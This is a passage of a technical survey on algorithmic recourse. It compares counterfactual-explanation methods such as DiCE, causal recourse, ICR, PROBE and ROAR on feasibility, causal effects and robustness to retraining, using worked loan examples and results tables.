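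### Continuous features and whole groups

A person can reach infinitely many salaries, so no program can list them all. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, instead draw random actions from the permitted set and count how many change the decision. If 299 draws all fail, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the permitted actions work, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. This is weaker than a proof, since someone with a single narrow way to get approved could easily count as having none.

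Cheon and colleagues applied the test to models that predict whether people released from prison in New York State will be arrested again. They assumed that defendants could clear their criminal records and join more programmes, but could not change their age or sentence. They found 5,084 people whose prediction of rearrest was effectively fixed. They give this as 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants in the data, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher. They then relaxed one limit at a time and found that age at release and a record of drug abuse mattered most, so the predictions depended more on these than on criminal history.

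Testing people one by one can miss those who haven't applied yet. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for whole ranges of feature values in which nobody has recourse under a linear model. They prove that a range has no recourse by combining the limits on people's features to contradict the approval requirement. Suppose a lender requires income plus five times savings to reach $225,000. If people in some group can't earn more than $100,000 or save more than $20,000, their total can't exceed $200,000, so none of them can get approved. The program searches for the largest range with such a proof, and takes under five seconds on average.

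A comparison on HELOC covered 155 groups of people who shared the same immutable features. Testing everyone in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but proofs covering every permitted combination of values confirmed this in only 54.2%. Some of the people without recourse whom the tests missed may never exist, because the proofs include even very unusual combinations.

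The method needs no data about individuals, so outsiders can use it on any published linear score. Lawless and colleagues ran it on a risk score for sentencing in Pennsylvania and found two groups, defined only by age and gender, that could never count as low-risk. According to Cheon and colleagues, one group is all male defendants under 21. They add that experts and outside auditors had reviewed the score without noticing this.

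### Impossible and missed actions

Since reachable sets give the right answer for each person, Kothari and colleagues could also count a generator's mistakes. They tested DiCE with the limits it can handle, those on single features. The shares are again of all refused people:

| Dataset | Model | DiCE returned an impossible action | DiCE missed an existing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 34.4% | 21.0% |
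| | XGBoost | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| | Random forest | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| | XGBoost | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| | Random forest | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| | XGBoost | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| | Random forest | 57.7% | 2.3% |

For XGBoost on HELOC, DiCE returned suggestions for 57.3% of people, and nearly three quarters of those suggestions were impossible. When DiCE misses an action, it produces an error message, but an impossible suggestion looks like any other advice. About 27% of people in this test got suggestions that changed five or more features, which makes a broken rule hard to spot. For the tree-based models, DiCE must have used one of its gradient-free searches. Kothari and colleagues didn't test Wachter's method or Growing Spheres.

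The tested version of Ustun and colleagues' method also handled only limits on single features. With the logistic regressions, it returned impossible actions for 41.1% of people in HELOC, 40.7% in Give Me Some Credit and 2.2% in German Credit. It almost never failed to find an action when one existed.

The linked rules therefore account for most of the problem, and leaving them out makes recourse look available to far more people than it is. On HELOC, Ustun and colleagues' method found an "action" for 99.9% of refused people when it enforced only immutable features, whole steps and sensible ranges. Adding the one-way limits reduced this to 85.9%. With every rule in force, the true figure was 77.8%.

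### Limits during the search and after it

Gradient searches can enforce simple limits at every step. For example, the newer generator in *ElliCE* (2026) keeps each immutable feature fixed by setting its gradient to zero. Generators that pick from a list of candidates can remove the forbidden ones before the search starts. The table shows how these techniques apply to the three generators. In the last two rows, the entries for Growing Spheres describe extensions that are not part of the published algorithm but would be easy to add.

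| Limit | Wachter's method | DiCE's gradient search | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Set the gradient to zero | Leave the feature off the list of those that may change | Sample only the other features |
| One direction only | Stop at the current value | Set the range to start or end at the current value | Discard points on the wrong side |
| Whole steps and categories | Run a separate search for each value | Round at the end and test again | Draw only permitted values |
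| Linked features | None | Filter the results, as with its rule on degrees | Discard points that break the rule before running the model |

Growing Spheres is the easiest of the three methods to adapt to features people cannot change, because it can test each random point against any rule and discard those that fail. The second stage has to apply the same test, since restoring one feature to its original value can break a rule that links it to another feature. The search becomes slow when many rules leave few valid points.

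Applying a limit after the search can only remove results. Suppose the applicant's employer has frozen salaries and she has no loans to pay off. With the MAD-weighted distance, Wachter's method returns the $25,000 raise, a filter rejects it, and she gets no advice. If the search holds her salary fixed from the start, it returns the option of an extra $5,000 in the bank. Asking DiCE for more counterfactuals helps, but as Kothari and colleagues point out, filtering is guaranteed to find every allowed action only if the search first generates every possible action. Changing a forbidden feature back after the search can undo the approval.

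Filtering is still worthwhile when a generator can't enforce a rule any other way. Kothari and colleagues' solver can check whether a suggested point is reachable, including for continuous features, so the system can report "nothing found" instead of giving impossible advice.

### Limits that differ from person to person

All these experiments gave everyone the same limits. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, studied what happens when limits differ from person to person. They distinguish hard limits, features a person can't change, from soft limits, features she would rather not change. They propose asking people, before the search, to rule out some features and rank or score the rest. In their experiments, however, they generated the preferences at random.

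Their main dataset is a simulated version of German Credit in which people can change up to four features: income, savings, and the amount and length of the loan. They compared two methods, both of which account for how changing one feature affects others. The first runs a grid search for each person and accepts only plausible results, meaning those at least as likely under the data as the person's current values. The second, iCARMA, is a neural network that is trained once and then quickly recommends actions for everyone. Its training favors plausible results but does not require them.

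| Features each person can change | Grid search: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features instead of four, the grid search fails for almost half of the people. iCARMA still finds a result for nearly everyone, but about half of its results are less likely than the person's current situation. Requiring a result to be at least as likely as the current situation is strict, since almost any large improvement in someone's finances makes her less typical. When Budde and colleagues dropped the plausibility requirement, the grid search's validity started higher but fell in much the same way.

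Budde and colleagues calculate average cost from valid recommendations only, which can make personal limits seem to have little effect. The grid search's average rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 when the number of features people could change fell from four to one. But with one feature, the search found nothing for 78% of people, so its average covers only the other 22%.

Soft limits hardly affect validity. When people ranked all four features and each step down the ranking added the same amount to the cost, the share of iCARMA's recommendations that involved a least-preferred feature fell from 85.2% to 2.9%. For the grid search, the share fell only from 61.4% to 44.3%, probably because the method requires plausible results. Budde and colleagues describe the trade-offs as milder than with hard limits, but iCARMA's plausibility still fell from 88.6% to 53.2%, nearly as far as when people could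 change only two features.

A ranking also may not show that a feature is impossible to change. If someone puts income last because she can't change it, the search will treat a raise as undesirable but possible, and may recommend it.

In a final experiment, Budde and colleagues let everyone change two features. One group was more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and the other the amount and length of the loan. Race was assigned at random, so it was unrelated to people's finances, but 90% of white people and only 5% of everyone else were put in the first group. Recourse became harder and less plausible for non-white people, and most of all for non-white women, because recourse was already harder for women. An audit that assumed the same limits for everyone would have missed the racial gap.

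## Why acting on a counterfactual can fail when features affect each other

Limits on a person's actions specify which features she can change, but not how those changes will affect other features. One of the loan applicant's counterfactuals raises her income by $25,000 and keeps her bank balance at $25,000. But if she gets a raise, she will probably save part of it.

Karimi and colleagues assume that people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary. For this applicant, that gives:

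balance = 0.3 × salary + 2,500

A $10,000 raise therefore adds $3,000 to her balance, and she reaches the threshold exactly (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points instead of 1, because she saves 30 cents of it and the lender multiplies savings by five. If she follows the counterfactual, she will look for a raise two and a half times as large as she needs.

Her savings could also fall as her salary rises. Suppose the better-paid jobs are all in an expensive city, where each extra dollar of salary reduces her savings by 30 cents. A $25,000 raise then reduces her savings by $7,500. She gains 25,000 points for salary and loses 37,500 for savings, so her score falls by 12,500, and a bigger raise would lower it further. The counterfactual is still valid, because the model would approve someone with a salary of $100,000 and $25,000 in the bank, but the raise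 would leave her with less than $25,000 in savings. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example from farming. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, which could cancel the gain in yield from moving a rice paddy uphill.

A structural causal model describes such dependencies. It has one equation per feature, which gives the feature's value from its direct causes and a background factor. The background factor covers every influence the model leaves out, such as a gift from the applicant's parents. For her balance, it is 2,500. An intervention replaces a feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the salary therefore changes the balance, but not the other way round. Balance is a descendant of salary, meaning it depends on salary directly or through other features.

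Some actions add to a feature instead of replacing its equation. Suppose the applicant gets a $5,000 raise, keeps saving 30% and borrows $2,500 from her family. Her balance rises to $29,000, which is enough for approval (80,000 + 5 × 29,000 = 225,000). A program that treats the borrowing as setting her balance to $27,500 would leave out the $1,500 she saves from the raise and predict a refusal. Karimi and colleagues say that somebody has to choose which kind of action is right for each feature before the search starts.

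### Two hidden assumptions

According to Karimi and colleagues, anyone who reads a counterfactual as a list of actions assumes that making the listed changes will lead to the counterfactual, and that a more distant counterfactual takes more effort to reach.

The first assumption holds if the features don't affect one another, or if the person keeps every other feature at its old value. But keeping a feature unchanged can take effort. In the expensive city, the applicant would have to find $7,500 to keep her balance at $25,000. The distance counts an unchanged balance as zero, so it leaves out this effort and the second assumption fails.

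Karimi and colleagues prove a proposition about the first assumption. If a person acts on exactly the features that a counterfactual changes, she will in general arrive at that counterfactual, and so be sure of the new decision, if and only if those features have no descendants among the rest. The proof follows from how each feature gets its new value:

- If she acts on feature i, its new value is x_i + δ_i, where δ_i is the change in the counterfactual.
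- If she doesn't, its new value is x_i + f_i(new values of its causes) − f_i(old values of its causes), where f_i is the feature's equation without the background factor.

If a feature doesn't depend on anything she changed, its causes keep their values, so the two f_i terms cancel and the feature stays at x_i. If there are no descendants, every feature she left alone stays the same, and she reaches the counterfactual exactly. If there is a descendant, at least one of its causes has changed, so its value normally changes too and she ends up somewhere else. The exception is when the descendant's equation is flat over that range, so the change in the cause has no effect.

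The extra $5,000 in the bank passes this test because no other feature depends on her balance. The raise fails it, but that means only that the raise isn't guaranteed to work. If she saves 30% of her salary, the $25,000 raise still gets her the loan, with 37,500 points to spare.

### The least costly intervention

Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the search for the nearest point with a search for the easiest action:

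minimise cost(A; x) over the available interventions A, subject to f(x_A) = y′

Here x_A is the person's features after the intervention and all its effects. For each candidate action, the program works out x_A in three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Recover the background factors from her current features. For the applicant's balance, this is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
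2. Replace the equations of the features she acts on. Her salary becomes 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything else with the same background factors. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

With the earlier MADs of $20,000 for salary and $3,000 for balance, this point is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 from her current situation. The $25,000 raise is closer, at 1.25, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would not return this point. But she has to bring about only the smaller raise, which accounts for 0.5 of the distance.

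If acting directly on the nearest counterfactual is possible and works, the best intervention never takes more effort, because the search for it also considers that action. The search can also use features that nobody can change directly. An applicant can't set her own credit score, for instance, but it may rise when her savings do.

To test the idea, Karimi and colleagues extended the exact solver MACE. They measured the effort an action requires the same way MACE measures distance, as change relative to each feature's range. In a simulation of the loan example, the $10,000 raise required about half as much effort as the nearest counterfactual, which was an extra $5,000 in the bank.

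They then used four features from the German credit data: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. People could get older and ask for less credit, and the repayment period changed only as a consequence. For one 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal search found that he could apply a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people who were refused credit, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than acting on the causal search's result when the classifier was logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

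The experiment measured how much effort people would need to make and did not check whether anyone's decision would really have changed. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features affect which and fitted equations for those effects to the data by linear regression. Their figures therefore show how much effort people would save if those equations were right.

### The case for leaving causes out

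Wachter and colleagues' defence of treating features as independent holds up well when a person is only checking her data for errors. If the lender recorded her salary as $75,000 when it is really $100,000, correcting the entry doesn't increase her balance. The $25,000 counterfactual is therefore right for this purpose, and the causal advice is wrong because it assumes her balance would rise with her salary.

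Their more important reason is practical. They consider it extremely difficult for an institution to model accurately how, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain the model to a layperson. They accept that counterfactuals from a causal model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but they aimed to show how much is possible with minimal assumptions.

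Karimi and colleagues agree that the true causal model is rarely known, and call this the main limitation of their approach. They reply that this limitation affects any method that recommends actions. A lender that passes on the nearest counterfactual as advice also assumes a causal model in which either no feature affects another or people can keep features from changing without effort. So the defence works for understanding and contesting decisions but not for recourse.

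### When nobody knows the equations

A lender may know that salary affects savings but not by how much. If the applicant saves only 10% of her $10,000 raise, it adds just $1,000 to her balance and leaves her 10,000 points short. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and they propose two ways to find actions that will probably work.

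The first method uses many possible equations, weights them by how well they fit the data, and predicts a range of results for each action. It relies on Gaussian processes, which estimate unknown curves and the uncertainty about them, and assumes that each background factor is normally distributed and is added to the rest of its equation. It recommends an action only if the average predicted score exceeds the threshold by at least a chosen number of standard deviations.

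Suppose the lender estimates that the applicant saves 30% of any raise, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A raise of R dollars then adds 2.5R points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5R. To leave a margin of two standard deviations, she needs 2.5R − 2(0.5R) = 1.5R = 25,000, a raise of about $16,700. This is $6,700 more than she would need if the lender were certain of the 30% rate, but still well below the $25,000 of the original counterfactual.

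The second method needs only the causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. It predicts the average effect of an action on similar people, where "similar" means having the same values for the features that the action doesn't affect. A raise affects the applicant's balance, so the method can't use her current balance. In the simulated data, the background factor for savings averages zero, while hers is 2,500. The method therefore predicts that she will have only $25,500 after a $10,000 raise, and the average person in her position would need a $15,000 raise to reach the threshold.

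In Karimi and colleagues' experiments, both methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignore the uncertainty.

### When several causal graphs fit the data

The causal graph may also be unknown. Data can show that two features are related without showing which affects the other, so several graphs often fit the data equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. Savings may help her pay off debt, or debt may prevent her from saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

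Sometimes no action works under every causal graph. Suppose a lender looks only at the bank balance, and an applicant can change only her salary. A large enough raise will get her the loan if salary affects balance, but no raise will help if balance affects salary instead. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this and offer two search methods, one for actions that work under every candidate graph and one for actions that work under a chosen share of them. Both methods fit Gaussian processes to each graph, so they also allow for uncertainty about the equations.

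They tested the methods on 1,000 simulated people per setting, fitting the equations to 128 observations at a time. Because they had created the data, they could check each action against the true causal model. In the table, "worked" is the share of recommended actions that really changed the decision, averaged over ten runs:

| Features | Candidate graphs | All graphs: found an action | All graphs: worked | 80% of graphs: found an action | 80% of graphs: worked |
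|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 92.5% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 54.8% | 93.0% | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 34.1% | 76.8% | 43.6% | 43.4% |

With 20 features, the stricter method produced advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. The looser method produced advice for 436 people but worked for only 184, so its advice failed for 252 people, almost three times the 90 failures under the stricter method. The looser method's advice can fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of them. All 436 actions had passed a second check against the fitted models, so a lender that ran only this kind of check would have missed the failures.

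The looser method was more useful in a simulated loan application where people couldn't change their savings directly. There were eight candidate graphs, and in some of them savings affected income rather than income affecting savings. The strict method found an action for only 1.9% of people. The looser method, which required success under half of the graphs, found one for 20.2%, and more people got an action that actually worked.

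Li and colleagues supplied the candidate graphs themselves and always included the true one. A lender would have to estimate the graphs from data and might leave out the true one. Li and colleagues also assumed that no hidden factor affects two features at once, and their larger tests covered only simple chains of features.

### Changing the decision without improving the outcome

Even if the causal model of the features is correct, following the advice may change the decision without improving the outcome being predicted. The loan applicant could borrow $5,000 from her family, leave it in her account until the loan comes through, and get approved without becoming any more likely to repay. Freiesleben's applicant with the two invented pets is a similar case.

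*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the actual outcome that the model tries to predict. Its example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops hides a symptom and may get a visitor in, but doesn't affect whether she is infected. Both nearest counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse can recommend the cough drops, because both aim only at acceptance.

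The problem arises from features that are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are of an infection. A model can predict well from effects, but changing them doesn't change the outcome. ICR therefore includes the outcome Y in the causal model, with Y = 1 as the good result, and solves

minimise cost(a; x) over actions a, subject to P(Y = 1 after a, given x) ≥ γ

where γ is the required chance of improvement. Only actions on causes of the outcome, such as getting vaccinated, can meet this condition for someone who doesn't already meet it.

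The person also needs the model to accept her after she improves. König and colleagues show that if the model's average score after the action equals γ, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the approval threshold. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so the average can reach γ only if at least this share of people are accepted. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this chance is at least 90%.

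If there are no hidden common causes, the best ordinary model already meets this requirement for averages over similar people, because acting on causes does not change the relation between the features and the outcome. To make predictions about one individual, the lender would need a second model that also uses her features from before she acted.

### How often acceptance comes without improvement

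König and colleagues compared the approaches on four simulated datasets. In one, about hiring programmers, a programmer's degree and experience affected their skill, which in turn affected their profile on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the profile, such as adding commits (saved code changes). Almost everyone who followed this advice got accepted, but almost nobody became more skilled. ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience.

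König and colleagues made this result very likely by treating one step up in education as equal in effort to 50,000 extra commits. Their experiment shows what happens when an effect is much easier to change than its cause, which is plausible for GitHub profiles but may not be for other features.

Even when every feature is a cause of the outcome, a person can be accepted by the model without achieving the good outcome. On one such dataset, everyone who followed their nearest counterfactual was accepted, but only 41% achieved the good outcome. The nearest counterfactual is at the decision boundary, where a person has only an even chance of that outcome if the model is accurate and its threshold is 0.5.

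Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, ran a small test of DiCE on invented data about students. Smith recovered each student's background factors, applied DiCE's changes and recalculated the outcome by hand. In 10 of 30 cases, the outcome did not match the class that the classifier had predicted. Five of these cases came from a dataset in which two of the grades had no influence on the outcome. For one student, DiCE raised one of these grades from 58.9 to 69.7, which left the outcome at 64, below the cut-off of about 67.

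The true number of conflicts may be 12. In two other cases from that dataset, DiCE changed only a grade with no influence, yet the outcome in Smith's table rises from 64.1 to 73.1. Smith considers the sample too small for firm conclusions.

ICR takes more effort than causal recourse, since earning a degree is harder than adding commits. König and colleagues argue that it is still in the applicant's interest. If an employer promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anyone's skills, it commits to hiring unqualified people. If it makes no such promise, applicants may follow the advice and then find that the model has changed. An alternative is to make the model rely less on easily manipulated features, but these often predict well, so the model would become less accurate.

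This argument depends on the model having a legitimate purpose. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable. They also recommend showing people ordinary counterfactuals, since someone refused because of her country of origin can object only if she knows that was the reason.

ICR needs even more causal knowledge than causal recourse, because someone has to decide which features cause the outcome and which are effects of it. A bank balance is hard to classify. Savings can make repayment more likely by covering a missed pay cheque, but they are also a sign of careful habits, which an applicant doesn't acquire by borrowing from her family to raise her balance.

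### When many people follow the same advice

If thousands of applicants borrowed money for a week before applying, a high balance would no longer predict repayment well. A lender that retrained its model on their records would give balance less weight, and might refuse the next applicants who followed the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect, in which the advice changes the data and then the model. It defines advice as performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone who reaches a point that the original model accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

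One of their examples is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. A model decides using a long-term safety score C and a quick examination E of the patient's mood that day, where higher values are better. The patient's actual safety that day is C plus random variation, and E is that safety plus further variation of the same size. The best prediction of safety is therefore the average of C and E, and the model approves the request when C + E is at least 0.

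A patient with C = −1 can get approval by giving answers that raise E to 1, although this doesn't make her safer. Once many patients do this, E becomes a weaker predictor, and the retrained model relies more on C. The decision boundary moves towards C = 0, so patients with a negative C who followed the advice are refused again.

Advice to act on a cause can fail too, if the model or the search also uses an effect. In another of König and colleagues' examples, half the applicants for a programming job have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the employer can't observe, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and non-graduates if it is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but non-graduates are active only if they are qualified.

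The original model accepts all graduates, because 55% of them are qualified, and refuses non-graduates who aren't active on GitHub. These people all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they follow the advice to get a degree, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is about 18% of them. Suppose they make up 20% of the data for the next model. The other 80% contains graduates too, half of that group, so the qualified share of all graduates is now

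(0.4 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%) / 0.6 ≈ 43%

This is below one half, so the new model refuses every graduate, including those who had a degree all along.

König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under either of two conditions, as long as people act only on causes. The first is that the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the second decision, as a patient's mood might be. The second is that a person's features give the same information about those influences before and after she acts. This holds for many simple equations, including linear ones with added noise. The hiring example doesn't meet the second condition, because an applicant's GitHub activity gives information about her autonomy only until she gets a degree.

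They also ran simulations with five types of equation and a model of first-year college grades fitted to real data. Each simulation had one cause and one effect, and the effect was easier to change. They retrained each model on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for people who followed nearest counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80 percentage points. The rate for people who followed ICR didn't change in any setting.

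König and colleagues conclude that institutions should recommend only actions that improve a person's qualifications. However, the size of the drop depends on how many people act on the advice, and a third of the training data is a large share. A lender whose advice reaches only a few applicants would see a much smaller drop.

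## Counterfactuals after retraining, noise and competition

A nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or barely past it, so an applicant who follows it gets her loan only if she makes the change exactly and the lender's model and threshold stay the same.

### Missing the target slightly

People rarely hit a target exactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of someone who needs a raise of $500 and gets $505 or $499.95. They model such errors as normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ in every feature. For a linear score, this gives

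chance that the decision stays favourable = Φ(margin / (σ‖w‖))

The margin is the score above the threshold at the counterfactual. ‖w‖ is the model's steepness under L2, and Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Errors in the features produce an error in the score with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, and the decision holds unless that error lowers the score by more than the margin. A counterfactual on the boundary has a margin of zero, so the chance that the decision holds is one half, however small the errors are.

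For the loan applicant, ‖w‖ is 25,000 points per MAD. Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of a MAD, which is $2,000 of salary and $300 in the bank. The error in her score then has a standard deviation of 2,500 points. The table applies this to the points that the three generators returned in earlier examples:

| Search | Margin | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method, λ = 1 | −25 | 49.6% |
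| Growing Spheres | 500 | 58% |
| DiCE, logit = score / 1,000 | 1,000 | 66% |
| DiCE, logit = score / 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.997% |

Wachter's method is the least robust because it stops just short of the boundary, while DiCE's robustness depends on the scale of the logit. Growing Spheres may overshoot the boundary by a lot when there are many features, but its second stage can remove the excess.

### PROBE: choosing a failure rate

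Turning the formula around gives the margin needed for a chosen failure rate r:

margin = σ‖w‖ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

To keep the failure rate at 5%, the applicant needs a margin of about 4,100 points, so she should aim for a raise of $29,100 instead of $25,000. For 1%, she needs $30,800. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that people should choose their own failure rate, since some would rather do more and be surer of the result.

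Their generator, PROBE, takes r as a setting and adds a penalty to a loss like Wachter's whenever the estimated failure rate is above r. It estimates that rate by treating the model as linear around the current point. According to the text, the search continues until the decision has flipped and the failure rate is below r, but the printed pseudocode stops as soon as either condition holds. That would leave the point at the boundary, with a failure rate of about one half. The published results are much better, so the mistake is probably only in the pseudocode.

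Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE with r = 35%. Each cell gives the average failure rate, then the average L1 distance from the input:

| Data and model | Wachter's method | Growing Spheres | PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 46%, 0.62 | 35%, 2.12 | 34%, 1.56 |
| Adult, network | 50%, 0.30 | 48%, 2.99 | 35%, 1.43 |
| COMPAS, linear | 47%, 0.22 | 30%, 0.73 | 28%, 0.63 |
| COMPAS, network | 46%, 0.20 | 43%, 0.81 | 33%, 0.80 |
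| Give Me Some Credit, linear | 45%, 0.49 | 48%, 0.28 | 24%, 0.60 |
| Give Me Some Credit, network | 43%, 0.26 | 45%, 0.12 | 25%, 0.47 |

The failure rates for Wachter's method are close to the one half the formula predicts. On the Adult network, the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were ten times as far from the original inputs as those from Wachter's method, but failed almost as often. Extra distance helps only if it takes the person deeper into the favourable region.

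The errors in this test were large. Features were scaled from 0 to 1 and σ was 0.1, which for salaries up to $200,000 means a standard deviation of $20,000. Few applicants would be happy with advice that fails a third of the time, but with smaller errors PROBE could have reached a much lower failure rate at little extra distance.

### What happened to old advice under new models

Lenders also retrain their models, which can shift the decision boundary so that someone who did exactly what the advice required is still refused. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) was an early test of this. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju trained a model, generated counterfactuals for the people it refused, trained a second model of the same type on different data, and counted how many of the counterfactuals the second model refused.

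They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, pupils' records from Jordan and Kuwait, and German Credit before and after a correction of coding errors. The table gives the share of counterfactuals from Wachter's method that failed under the second model:

| Model | Bail | Schools | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
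| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | none found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

No type of model gave reliable recourse on all three datasets. Higher accuracy didn't prevent failures either. On the bail data, the second logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the first but rejected nearly everyone who had followed the advice. On German Credit, causal recourse never failed with logistic regression but failed in 96% of cases with a random forest. The school results are the weakest evidence about ordinary retraining, because they come from about 250 pupils and the second model was for a different country.

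Rawal and colleagues also prove that, of two counterfactuals for the same person, the nearer one is on average at least as likely to fail as the farther one. The proof assumes that the farther counterfactual also lies farther past the decision boundary, which was hardly true of Growing Spheres on the Adult network.

If a linear model's boundary moves a distance δ deeper into the favourable region, a fraction 1 − e^(−ρδ) of counterfactuals fail, where 1/ρ is their average depth past the original boundary. About 10% fail if the boundary moves by a tenth of that depth, and 63% fail if it moves by the whole depth. The formula assumes that the search has the same chance of stopping at each step past the boundary. If the search always stopped right at the boundary, even a tiny move would invalidate all its results.

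### ROAR: preparing for the worst new model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, responded with a generator called ROAR, which solves

min over x′, max over δ in Δ: loss(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ d(x, x′)

Here w is the model's weights, δ is a change to them and Δ is the set of changes to prepare for, such as every weight moving by at most 0.1. Unlike in Wachter's loss, λ multiplies the distance. ROAR alternates between finding the change in weights that is worst for the current x′ and moving x′ to lower the loss under those changed weights. For a neural network, it first fits a linear model near the input and applies these steps to that model.

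Suppose the lender's weight on savings is now 5 but could be anything from 4 to 6 after retraining. If the applicant saves another $5,000 and the weight falls to 4, her total is 75,000 + 4 × 30,000 = 195,000, which is 30,000 short. To qualify even in this worst case, she needs to save an extra $12,500 instead of $5,000, or get a $50,000 raise instead of $25,000. If the weight stays at 5, at least half of either change will have been unnecessary.

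Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the two versions of German Credit, on small-business loans from different periods and on two Portuguese schools. "Kept" is the share of counterfactuals that the second model approved:

| Data | Model | Wachter's method: L1 | Wachter's method: kept | ROAR: L1 | ROAR: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
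| | Network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Business loans | Logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| | Network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Schools | Logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| | Network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

ROAR's recommendations remained valid much more often, but they usually required moving a greater distance, about three times as far on German Credit. In the one case where ROAR's distance was shorter than that of Wachter's method, Wachter's method can't have found the nearest points. Ustun and colleagues' method reached the favourable side at a distance of only 1.50 in that case, though just 16% of its results remained valid.

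The two studies got different results on German Credit. With logistic regression, 4% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method failed in Rawal and colleagues' experiment, compared with 46% in this one. Both studies nominally used the same method, type of model and pair of datasets, so details such as the search settings must matter a great deal.

Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper bound on ROAR's extra distance, but it is very loose. At 95% confidence, one term alone is 1.22 times the largest distance between any two points in the feature space. ROAR also doesn't guarantee protection. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) explains that ROAR may search for the worst weights with gradient ascent, which can stop at a local maximum.

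In Pawelczyk and colleagues' results for linear models, PROBE's counterfactuals are nearer than ROAR's but less robust, although they write that PROBE's are both nearer and more robust than those of ROAR and a similar method. ROAR's counterfactuals were 2.3 to 4.7 times as far away, but their failure rate was zero, compared with 24% to 34% for PROBE's. ROAR was less dependable on neural networks, where it found a counterfactual for only 6% of people in the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

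### Seven robust methods on German Credit

In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues compared later methods on the same pair of datasets. They generated counterfactuals for a network trained on German Credit, then ran them through a network trained on South German Credit, the corrected version. They did not test Wachter's method, DiCE or Growing Spheres.

| Method | What it guards against | Approved by the first network | Approved by both |
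|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | Worst-case weights, using a prediction of the next model | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | Shifts in the data | 100% | 76% |
| CVAS | Future models | 92% | 70% |
| TReX | Other equally accurate models | 100% | 70% |
| ROAR | Worst-case weights | 90% | 68% |
| APAS | Small changes to the model | 92% | 42% |
| PROBE | Errors in carrying out the change | 60% | 34% |

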